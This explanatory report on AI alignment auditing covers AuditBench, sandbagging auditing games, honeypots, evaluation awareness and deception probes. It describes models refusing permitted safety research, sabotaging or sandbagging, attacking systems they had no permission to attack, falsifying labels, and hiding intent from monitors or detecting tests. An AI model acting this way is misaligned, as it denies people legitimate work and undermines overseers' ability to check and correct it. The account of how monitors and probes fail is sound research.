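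A model's training affected auditors' success as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2 percent of the time with models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of audits of the two groups trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0 percent, which implies an average of about 31 percent for models trained on conversations. A developer who tested this tool only on models trained on documents would conclude that it finds more than four in five hidden behaviours.

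Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity gave mixed results. When concealment was weaker, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models trained on documents, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. When concealment was stronger, they lowered success by about 3.5 points. One reason is that they produce a lot of irrelevant output. For example, steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating these.

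Agents also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents reported sycophancy. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they suited few of the benchmark's behaviours. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the results of Petri audits can depend on the background material the auditor receives. A more capable auditor than Haiku might use its tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent concludes from it to narrow.

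Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended flaws. An error in the data for the stronger concealment training caused some AuditBench models to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. An auditor who reported this would have been right about the model but received no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had raised the success rate to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. That result isn't directly comparable with the 58.0 percent in the table.

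### Sixteen audits in parallel

Automated audits are cheap enough to run many at once, which might make up for a low success rate. Suppose a developer runs 16 plain-chat audits of one model, each with a 35.5 percent chance of finding its hidden behaviour. If the audits are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.645¹⁶, or about 0.09 percent.

This calculation treats every model as equally hard to audit. But the 35.5 percent is an average over 56 models, and very different sets of models could produce it. The table shows how much the distribution matters, even though a single audit succeeds about 35.5 percent of the time in every row.

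| Invented distribution of difficulty | Chance that at least one of 16 audits succeeds |
|---|---|
| 35.5% for every model | 99.9% |
| 95% for 30% of models, 10% for the rest | 87% |
| 95% for 37% of models, 1% for the rest | 46% |
| Always for 35.5% of models, never for the rest | 35.5% |

AuditBench's results clearly differ from the first row. Plain-chat agents identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. If the behaviours had been equally difficult to find, each count would have been about 23. In one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agents found the behaviour in only one of 16 audits. If that is the true rate, another 16 audits would have only about a 64 percent chance of finding it. Shenoy and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their adapter, which produced a correct description at least sometimes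 for 50 of the 56 models and never for the other six.

Varying the tools helps more than repeating the same audit. On the model that was sceptical of regulation, four other tools succeeded in 8, 14, 15 and 15 of 16 audits. If the four failed independently, one audit with each would find the behaviour more than 99.9 percent of the time. But an auditor only learns which tools suit a behaviour after finding it. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so a varied set of these tools would probably miss many of the same behaviours.

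Pooling the audits also increases the number of mistakes. Sixteen audits produce 160 guesses, and at the average success rate about six of the audits would include a right guess. For the model that was sceptical of regulation, only one would. AuditBench's grader can pick out the right guess because it has the answer, but a developer auditing a new model wouldn't have it. A success in AuditBench therefore means only that the right answer is among the auditor's guesses. The benchmark also has no benign models, so its results don't include a false-alarm rate. If a single audit wrongly flagged 5 percent of benign models, 16 independent audits would raise at least one false alarm for 56 percent of them.

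After several audits, a developer does better to merge duplicate guesses and test each remaining one on fresh prompts, with a model that lacks the suspected behaviour for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues consider it much easier to check a guess than to come up with the right one. Keeping only the guesses that several audits agree on would discard the single correct guess about regulation, much as averaging hid the evidence against two of Anthropic's saboteurs. It could also favour errors that the agents share. Half of the agents that read Petri's summaries went on to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

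### False alarms in a game about sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the AI Security Institute in which false alarms decided the result. A red team trained two models to underperform on some capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the abilities. The team also trained three benign models and gave some of the five models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

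In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. Taylor and Bloom report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the team was more than 90 percent confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. It gave one of the real sandbaggers a 25 percent chance of sandbagging and recommended deploying only that model.

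The blue team then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified two of the five correctly. It identified the sandbagger it had recommended and cleared one benign model, but it missed the other sandbagger and still labeled two benign models as sandbaggers. Flipping a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average.

The sandbaggers were hard to detect because the red team had trained them to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like ordinary incompetence. In a practice game, a model that had learned from instructions to underperform made obviously deliberate errors, and the blue team caught it easily. The distracting habits made benign models look suspicious in transcripts and triggered false warnings from the probes. The probes gave a correct warning on one sandbagger, but the blue team had seen too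 many false ones to rely on it. They didn't work at all on the other sandbagger.

Training a model on a single correct demonstration from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that this may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect demonstration is hard to produce. Much alignment research consists of such tasks. Training on demonstrations from other tests failed when a model sandbagged only selectively.

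The blue team ran out of time before it trained the models on every test, and later analysis showed that one more test would have exposed the sandbagger it missed. Taylor and Bloom also question whether the game distinguished fairly between guilty and innocent models. A password-locked model does better under a particular condition, but so would a benign model once it had the right prompt or training. The distinction that matters for safety is whether the model underperforms for a purpose of its own, and the red team's planted behaviour did not settle that.

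Shenoy and colleagues later applied their introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers, and 33.0 percent of the responses included a claim of some form of sandbagging. The rate was 15.8 percent for AuditBench models, which don't sandbag. The difference is a real signal, but the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The tool would also need careful calibration before use in a blind audit, because it produced false claims in about one in six responses from the AuditBench models.

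### Whether planted objectives are a fair test

The main objection to all these games is that a planted objective may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. If planted objectives are easier to find, the games make audits look better than they are.

There is good evidence that some planted objectives are easier to find than objectives that develop in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms (models with deliberately trained flaws) and found that training on a narrow topic leaves signs of that topic in a model's internal activity. Ordinary training covers a vast range of material, so an objective that develops during it might not leave such a concentrated trace. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 game succeeded by finding a small set of incriminating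 documents, which might not exist in a real case. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of the tricks that made their saboteurs confess work only because of how those models were trained.

Other planted objectives may be harder to find. A red team can train a model to sandbag directly, so the model doesn't need to reason about when to do it. Taylor and Bloom expect that a model with its own motives would often have to plan, and that auditors might read the plan in its written reasoning. Their sandbagging models may have acted only by reflex, without representing themselves as deceiving anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that fine-tuning in general shapes what a model does more than what it believes. A detector that fails on such a model might still work on one that deceives strategically. But a strategic model could also adapt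 to the auditors' methods, which a model acting by reflex cannot do.

The planted behaviour may also be weaker than the testers assume. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed a check, fixed in advance, that they clearly showed their planted behaviour. We learn little about an auditor from its failure to find a behaviour that is barely present. The main AuditBench results come from models built on Llama. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, all of these models showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original model did.

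So the bias could go either way, and its size probably depends on details of the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organisms. AuditBench's range from 22.2 to 51.3 percent for the same 14 behaviours is consistent with this. The questioning tricks that worked on Anthropic's reward-model sycophant failed on the copy, which is also consistent with it.

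One reply is to plant objectives using several training methods and see which audits work across all of them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which method best imitates a future model with a real hidden objective. It guards against relying on a tool that works with only one kind of training, but an objective that arises naturally could still be harder to find than any of the planted ones. Another reply is to make the planted flaws more realistic. *How to train your model organism* proposes training models with planted flaws to meet several criteria at once, and its checks include whether the models' internal activity and written reasoning look natural.

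The most direct reply is to test auditing methods on behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's early auditing agent found one in Claude 4, a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Kane and colleagues studied another in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. An AI researcher with this fault would invent experimental results. The behaviour didn't appear on the study's ordinary test prompts, though an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger it.

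Their method is to train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model picks it up. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training. When they trained 5 percent of these weights, Qwen's tendency to falsely claim it had run code reached 64 percent of its level under full training. Lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the earlier search had looked for but not found, stayed at zero. The method also distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check from the original Qwen3-14B. In this case, a technique that worked on planted behaviours also worked on natural ones.

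Auditors would still have to suspect a behaviour before using this method, because they need examples of that behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. As with natural errors in code and papers, they could test it only on behaviours already discovered, so the share of natural behaviours that an audit misses remains unknown.

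## Honeypots and models that recognise tests

Unlike an auditing game, which tests the auditors, a honeypot tests the model itself by giving it a chance to misbehave and recording what it does. Nobody has to train a flaw into the model first, so a company can run honeypots on the same system it wants to use as a researcher. The result is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real work, but recent models often write in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

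### How testers build a honeypot

The tester needs a believable task in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. The model must also have an honest way to finish or decline the task, and some reason to think nobody is watching closely. The tester should decide in advance what counts as a failure, because a long transcript nearly always contains something that looks suspicious in hindsight.

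In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built honeypots set in an AI company's research laboratory. The model under test works as a research assistant in a simulated copy of Claude Code, and another model simulates the user and the output of every tool. They vary the purpose and method of the research, whether the model under test is also the subject of the research, and whether it works alone or with a user.

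In one such combination, the model helps to decide what its replacement will be like. It summarises experiments on several versions of a model that shares its name, all retrained in ways meant to reduce self-preservation. If the tester writes the results so that version B clearly shows the least self-preservation, an honest summary recommends B. A model that wanted to keep its present values could recommend version A, which has changed less, or leave out the experiment that favours B.

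The tester knows that A is the wrong answer, but not whether the model chose it on purpose. Running the same task with another model's name helps distinguish sabotage from error. If the model recommends A in 5 percent of 200 runs under either name, it is probably making mistakes. If it recommends A in 15 percent of runs when its own replacement is at stake and 5 percent otherwise, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

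Grading is difficult even when the answer is known. For each scenario, Souly and colleagues gave an AI grader a description of good work, poor work and possible sabotage. The grader flagged a small share of transcripts. People reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm. In most, the model being tested had given a reasonable justification for a choice that was not the best one.

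### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

A failure shows that the model will do a particular thing in at least one situation, even if it passes in others. The developer still has to find out why, because the model may have misunderstood the task or correctly concluded that nothing in the scenario was real. The developer can study the transcript, vary the situation, and check whether the behaviour goes away after retraining.

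A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The model may have had no wish to misbehave, as the developer hopes, but it may also have overlooked the opportunity, lacked the skill to use it, suspected a test, or chosen to wait for a better one. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping notice.

Testers can rule out some of these explanations. They can read the model's reasoning to see whether it noticed the opportunity. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates willingness from ability by measuring whether agents scheme unprompted and whether they can carry out a scheme when testers guide them. An agent that fails even with guidance passed the honeypot because it lacked the skill to scheme, so its successor may not pass. Suspicion and patience are harder to rule out, because repeating a honeypot won't catch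 a schemer that recognises it every time.

Refusals also weaken a clean result, because a model that declines the task never reaches the opportunity for sabotage. In Souly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused. For example, they objected to research that would make models less autonomous, or said that an AI system should not help train itself. Those runs provide evidence about the models' willingness to help with safety research, but hardly any about whether they would covertly sabotage it.

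### Sabotage in a simulated laboratory

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the two models that often refused, or by Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. In UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues extended the tests to 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models, and again found no unprompted sabotage. Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so the absence of sabotage in their results is more informative than it was for the earlier models.

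The 297 scenarios recombine a limited set of purposes and methods, so they aren't independent tests. If they were, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of sabotage at about 1 percent per scenario. Every model also left some tasks partly unfinished. This could be incompetence, but a model that wanted to slow down safety research might do the same.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a continuation test. They used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, presented it to the model under test as its own earlier work, and recorded whether the model corrected the problem or carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it told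 the user in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Those results are worrying, but they are only indirect evidence about a model that starts with a clean history. UK AISI does not know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to begin it. The test is more directly relevant to a laboratory where one model takes over another's unfinished project. The test also depends on the model accepting the inserted work as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models distinguished inserted or edited turns from their own at above-chance rates, sometimes from superficial cues such as style or formatting. Kirk and colleagues found this ability low in all four models in their own tests.

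### Honeypots that rank the same models differently

Some honeypots have a much clearer rule for failure. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's newest flagship model, describes a test that uses the hardest exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI planted another flag in surrounding software that the agent had no permission to attack. Reaching it took substantial effort, so an agent could hardly do it by accident.

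GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had attacked a real company during an evaluation. It says it did not train Astra on honeypots of this kind, but OpenAI did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, so the test measured whether that training generalised to the honeypot. OpenAI warns that finding no substantial attacks in a test with two planted services does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

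A test by the British AI Security Institute gave the opposite ranking. The institute simulated a difficult cyber exercise in which the agent appears to have internet access by accident, and counted how often it attacked outside software projects. Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2 percent for a pre-release Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol. Astra's greater skill may account for part of the difference, if it succeeded more often at the attacks it tried. Even so, a developer who had seen only the planted-flag result would have expected Astra to do better on this test too.

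Apollo Research tested whether the same two models would falsify data labels in a simulated study of AI welfare. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17 percent. Running thousands of copies revealed a fault in Astra that a test of 100 runs would have missed about 84 percent of the time (0.9983¹⁰⁰). When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

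### How far small changes move the rates

The Apollo result suggests that a few sentences of instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, by researchers at LASR Labs and Google DeepMind, examined this with models from four companies. In its four scenarios, an agent could protect itself, acquire resources or guard its goals, but could always finish the task honestly instead. Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 3 percent of runs of one scenario, and no other combination of model and scenario produced any scheming.

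The researchers then added short passages to the agents' instructions. Passages from earlier evaluations, written to provoke misbehaviour, raised the scheming rate to as much as 91 percent. The researchers also tested nine passages from the instructions of real commercial products. Eight left the rate near zero, and one raised it to 59 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Change to the test | Model | Misbehaviour in the two versions |
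|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has one file-editing tool | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% and 59% |
| Whether the rules explicitly put the internet out of bounds (UK AISI) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.4% and 12.0% |
| Whether the agent sees a policy on asking for confirmation (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% and 18.8% |
| Whether the agent sees the same policy (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 3.0% and 3.4% |

Some of these changes have effects that are easy to explain, since an agent that has read an explicit prohibition is less likely to misread its permissions. Other effects are harder to predict. The same change of tools had opposite effects on different models, and stronger oversight raised Gemini's scheming by up to 25 points, apparently because it drew attention to the opportunity. The detailed variations cover one scenario and one model, with 100 runs each, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

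*AutoHoney* describes honeypots in four real codebases, where agents received a goal through their instructions or planted documents. Having a goal, the severity of the threat to it and the breadth of the task all strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than having one, and even agents told to promote mechanical pencils schemed at substantial rates. These results are evidence of how a model pursues a goal that conflicts with its task, but not of whether a model would have such a goal without being given one.

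A single rate of misbehaviour therefore means little without the setup that produced it. If one in nine sets of product instructions raises scheming to 59 percent and the others leave it near zero, the average is about 6.6 percent. A developer that ran 10,000 tests with one randomly chosen set would have an eight in nine chance of seeing almost no scheming. It would learn more by spreading those tests across many sets of instructions and tools, including the ones its own staff will use.

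### Bowman's bumpers

No honeypot, audit or monitor is reliable enough alone, but a developer might still be safe if several of them would have to fail together. Samuel Bowman develops this idea in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman thinks alignment theory will not advance fast enough to predict whether a particular training run has succeeded, so he prioritises noticing and correcting failures.

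The developer trains a model and audits it at several points with many methods at once, including behavioural tests and inspection of its internal activity. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds training as far as necessary, changes the training method and tries again. The loop ends when the model shows no more warning signs. Monitoring continues after release, and a serious warning restarts the loop. Bowman's early example is Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions revealed reward hacking, and Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

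Bowman hopes that the loop will end after fairly few attempts and that a model which gets through it will very probably be aligned. He thinks that around half a dozen well-made checks could be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts. He doesn't extend this confidence to systems that reason about AI safety far better than people do, because they might find ways round the checks that no human tester would think of.

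An illustrative calculation shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose each of six independent checks misses half of all misaligned models. Together they miss 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. Suppose also that aligned models always pass and that the developer retrains until a model does. If *a* is the share of training attempts that produce an aligned model and *m* is the share of misaligned models that all the checks miss, the chance that the final model is misaligned is:

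(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the developer needs about two attempts on average, and the final model has a 1.5 percent chance of being misaligned. If only 5 percent do, the developer needs about 15 attempts, and the chance is about 23 percent, even though the checks are equally good. A developer that has to retrain many times should therefore suspect that its methods rarely produce aligned models, and should place less trust in the model that finally passes.

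Repeatedly changing the training in response to warnings can also make the checks less reliable, because each change selects slightly for models that don't trigger the warnings. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent, varied checks might do this thousands of times without much damage, but that a handful of repetitions could defeat two or three poor checks. He proposes that a team with full knowledge of the checks try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If the team succeeds, the developer learns where the checks are weak. If it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can try only a few of the many ways in which a model could be misaligned.

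The calculation also assumes that the checks fail independently. A model that recognises tests could pass every behavioural check for the same reason. If recognising tests lets misaligned models pass four of the six checks, the remaining two miss 25 percent of them instead of 1.6 percent. The case for bumpers therefore depends heavily on how well models can tell a test from real work.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

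Researchers usually measure test recognition by the share of test runs in which a model mentions, in its reasoning or output, that it might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this share rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over one OpenAI training run. The rates for later models vary widely, partly because the tests differ.

| Test | Model and setting | Runs that mention a test |
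|---|---|---|
| Simulated research laboratory (Souly and colleagues) | Opus 4.5 preview, without reasoning | 12.7% |
| | Opus 4.5 preview, with reasoning | 17.1% |
| | Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 26.5% |
| | Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 36.3% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, same effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50.6% |
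| Simulated coding work (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often mentioned being tested and the testing lasted only three days. But models that suspect a test do not always act on the suspicion. Souly and colleagues often saw a model raise the possibility, carry on with the task and later reason as if the situation were real.

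OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Measuring oversight gaming comes closer to what a tester wants to know, but it depends on another AI system's reading of the model's reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the action. The dispute over Astra's planted-flag result illustrates this difficulty. Critics point out that in about half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, and argue that it probably recognised the setup. OpenAI replies that most of this reasoning was about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. A model could consider that possibility without recognising that the other flag was a trap.

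All these figures miss suspicions that a model does not write down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared three measures across six open models: whether internal activity distinguishes tests from other situations, whether the models mention tests, and whether altering that activity changes their behaviour. The three measures did not match, so a model that never mentions a test may still distinguish tests from other situations internally. In the Olmo family, which the researchers could examine at several stages of training, the internal signal was present before any training as an assistant.

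Testers can also ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues showed models two transcripts and asked which came from a test, or asked a model at the end of a task whether it had been in one. These questions measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that answers correctly may never have considered the question while working, but a scheming model could use the same ability to behave differently in tests. All the newer models in Kirk and colleagues' study reliably distinguished the sabotage scenarios from records of real use when asked.

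### Tests built from records of real work

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can be unconvincing, for instance when a simulated user writes oddly or a tool returns obviously fake output. The task itself can also seem unlikely, because few people ask an AI system to reduce its own self-preservation.

Records of real work help make a simulated environment more realistic. The team took logs of its own institute's use of Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in the simulation. Models then tried to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and most did worse than chance. But even in this more realistic environment, the models could pick out the simulation when it contained an opportunity for sabotage, often because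 the situation was more sensitive than anything in the real logs.

OpenAI avoids unlikely tasks by using real ones. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both Sol and Astra write a new one. A simulator supplied the tool output. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.

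Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063 percent of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135 percent). In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's secret key to read messages while investigating duplicate notifications. No task reached level 4, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such misconduct is about one task in 18,000, provided that the tasks are independent and the monitor would detect such a plan. OpenAI has seen only false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor trigger level 4.

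The simulation was fairly convincing. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50 percent. Even so, Astra mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original records. Those records came from several models, so Astra's own habits may account for some of the increase. Astra was also continuing conversations that other models had begun, and it may sometimes have noticed that the earlier turns were not its own.

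Tests of this kind estimate how a new model will do work that people already give to AI systems, but a company that has never let an AI researcher choose its successor has no record of that decision to replay. Only the last turn in each replay is also new, so a plan that takes weeks to develop would probably not appear.

### Tests inside live work

A tester can also place a honeypot among a model's real tasks, with the usual files, tools and colleagues around it. *AutoHoney* takes a step in this direction by using real codebases, although it assigned its agents goals. Using live work removes many of the signs of a simulation, but it limits what testers can stage, because they must make sure that misbehaviour would do no damage and that nobody acts on the planted material. A company could fairly easily hide a few hundred such tests among its routine coding tasks, but not a hundred planted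 evaluations of a successor model, because its staff might do only a few real ones each year.

A test could still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested, as long as it would be equally suspicious in real work. Souly and colleagues make this point about suspicion that comes from the task itself. If a model doubts every request to evaluate its successor, whether staged or real, its behaviour in the honeypot may be a good guide to its behaviour when the request is real. The honeypot is a less reliable guide if the model can tell staged requests from real ones.

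### Comparing behaviour with and without suspicion

If suspicion makes a model behave better, it should misbehave more in runs where it suspects nothing. *AutoHoney* found this pattern in most cases, but some agents misbehaved even after recognising the test. OpenAI made a similar comparison in its coding simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer across all tasks. Stated suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's better result on routine work.

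This comparison cannot detect when a model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. That possibility is harder to dismiss with Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The tasks that arouse suspicion may also differ from the rest. If models mention tests mainly when the stakes are high, removing the runs that mention them also removes the situations that matter most.

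Experiments that change a model's suspicion provide stronger evidence. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that awareness of being tested reduced covert misbehaviour and that lack of awareness increased it. Souly and colleagues lowered suspicion by making their simulation more realistic. All the models they compared mentioned tests less often than in the original version of Petri, and the researchers saw no sabotage. This is some evidence in the models' favour, but they remained too suspicious for it to be conclusive. Researchers can also alter the internal activity associated with tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that this changed how often models mentioned a test, but a model that stops mentioning a test may still act on its suspicion.

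### The cost of deceiving the model

A developer that stages thousands of dramatic situations gives its models good reason to doubt that any of them are real. If a company runs 999 fake evaluations of a successor for every real one, a model that knows this should put the odds of a test at 999 to 1, even during the real one. This deters a schemer that cannot tell real evaluations from fake ones, because it risks exposure every time it misbehaves, but it also gives a well-meaning model a reason to take the real evaluation less seriously.

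The second effect may already cause harm. OpenAI notes that a model can behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. In the AI Security Institute's cyber test, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacked only targets that it correctly judged to be fake, the test would be notably weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions.

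Deception also makes it harder to use AI systems to build the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format the descriptions of Souly and colleagues' scenarios because doing so would assist research on deception. In another project, it objected to editing transcripts so that models under evaluation would report being in real use. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work was important, but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused. These are two anecdotes, and the newer models refuse far less often, so this problem may be temporary.

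The loss of credibility could last longer. A developer may one day need to tell an AI researcher truthfully that a decision is real and that people depend on it. The developer could try to keep such statements believable by promising never to stage a test in one reserved channel. Well-meaning models would then know they could believe what they read there, but a scheming model would also know that nothing in that channel was a test.

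## Checks on a model's internal activity

A model that recognises a honeypot can behave well in it, but its internal activity may still differ from that of a model with no disposition to misbehave. If researchers could read that difference, they might find the disposition without waiting for the model to act on it. This would help most with scheming, because a long record of good results provides so little evidence about it. Researchers have several ways to read internal activity, and some work very well on models with planted flaws.

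### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token and its context as a list of thousands of numbers, the activation vector. A linear probe turns this vector into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from two sets of examples, such as honest and deceptive statements. They can fit the weights by logistic regression, or subtract the average vector of the honest set from that of the deceptive set.

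Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

In 2024, Anthropic tried the subtraction method on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from two short texts. The question "Are you a helpful AI?" appeared in both, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other, then used the result to score coding requests before the model had written anything. The probe distinguished requests that would trigger sabotage from other requests with an AUROC of 0.993.

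The same method found no such difference in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, which is reassuring. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953 on the sleeper agent, and probes built from questions that merely had an obvious true answer scored up to 0.987. The coming sabotage was so prominent in the model's activations that a lucky random choice of direction could detect it. Anthropic suspects that its method of planting the backdoor may have caused this, and does not know whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have a similar signal.

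The probe also worked only when the trigger was present. It detected sabotage that was about to happen, but did not flag the same model when the prompt gave the year as 2023. A model that would sabotage work only on a particular occasion could therefore pass this kind of check until the occasion arrives or a tester simulates it convincingly.

### Probes for deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its training examples are simple facts, which the model states after being told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The wording is the same in both cases. Natarajan and colleagues also leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe has to learn from the intention to deceive instead of from whether the statement is true. The 2025 probe had an AUROC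 above 0.96 on examples of sandbagging and concealing insider trading, neither of which resembled its training data. But it sometimes flagged honest answers, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers by Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They also trained probes with 23 other pairs of instructions, most aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The table gives the AUROC for some of the sets.

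| Kind of deception | General probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on explicit instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

For lies under pressure, the general probe was worse than guessing because it usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. Probes trained and tested on answers from the same set scored at least 0.993 in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive answers, but it differs between kinds of deception. The researchers picked the best targeted probe for each set after seeing the results, which probably inflates the scores in the last column. A single probe they chose beforehand, using a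 few held-out samples, averaged 0.721.

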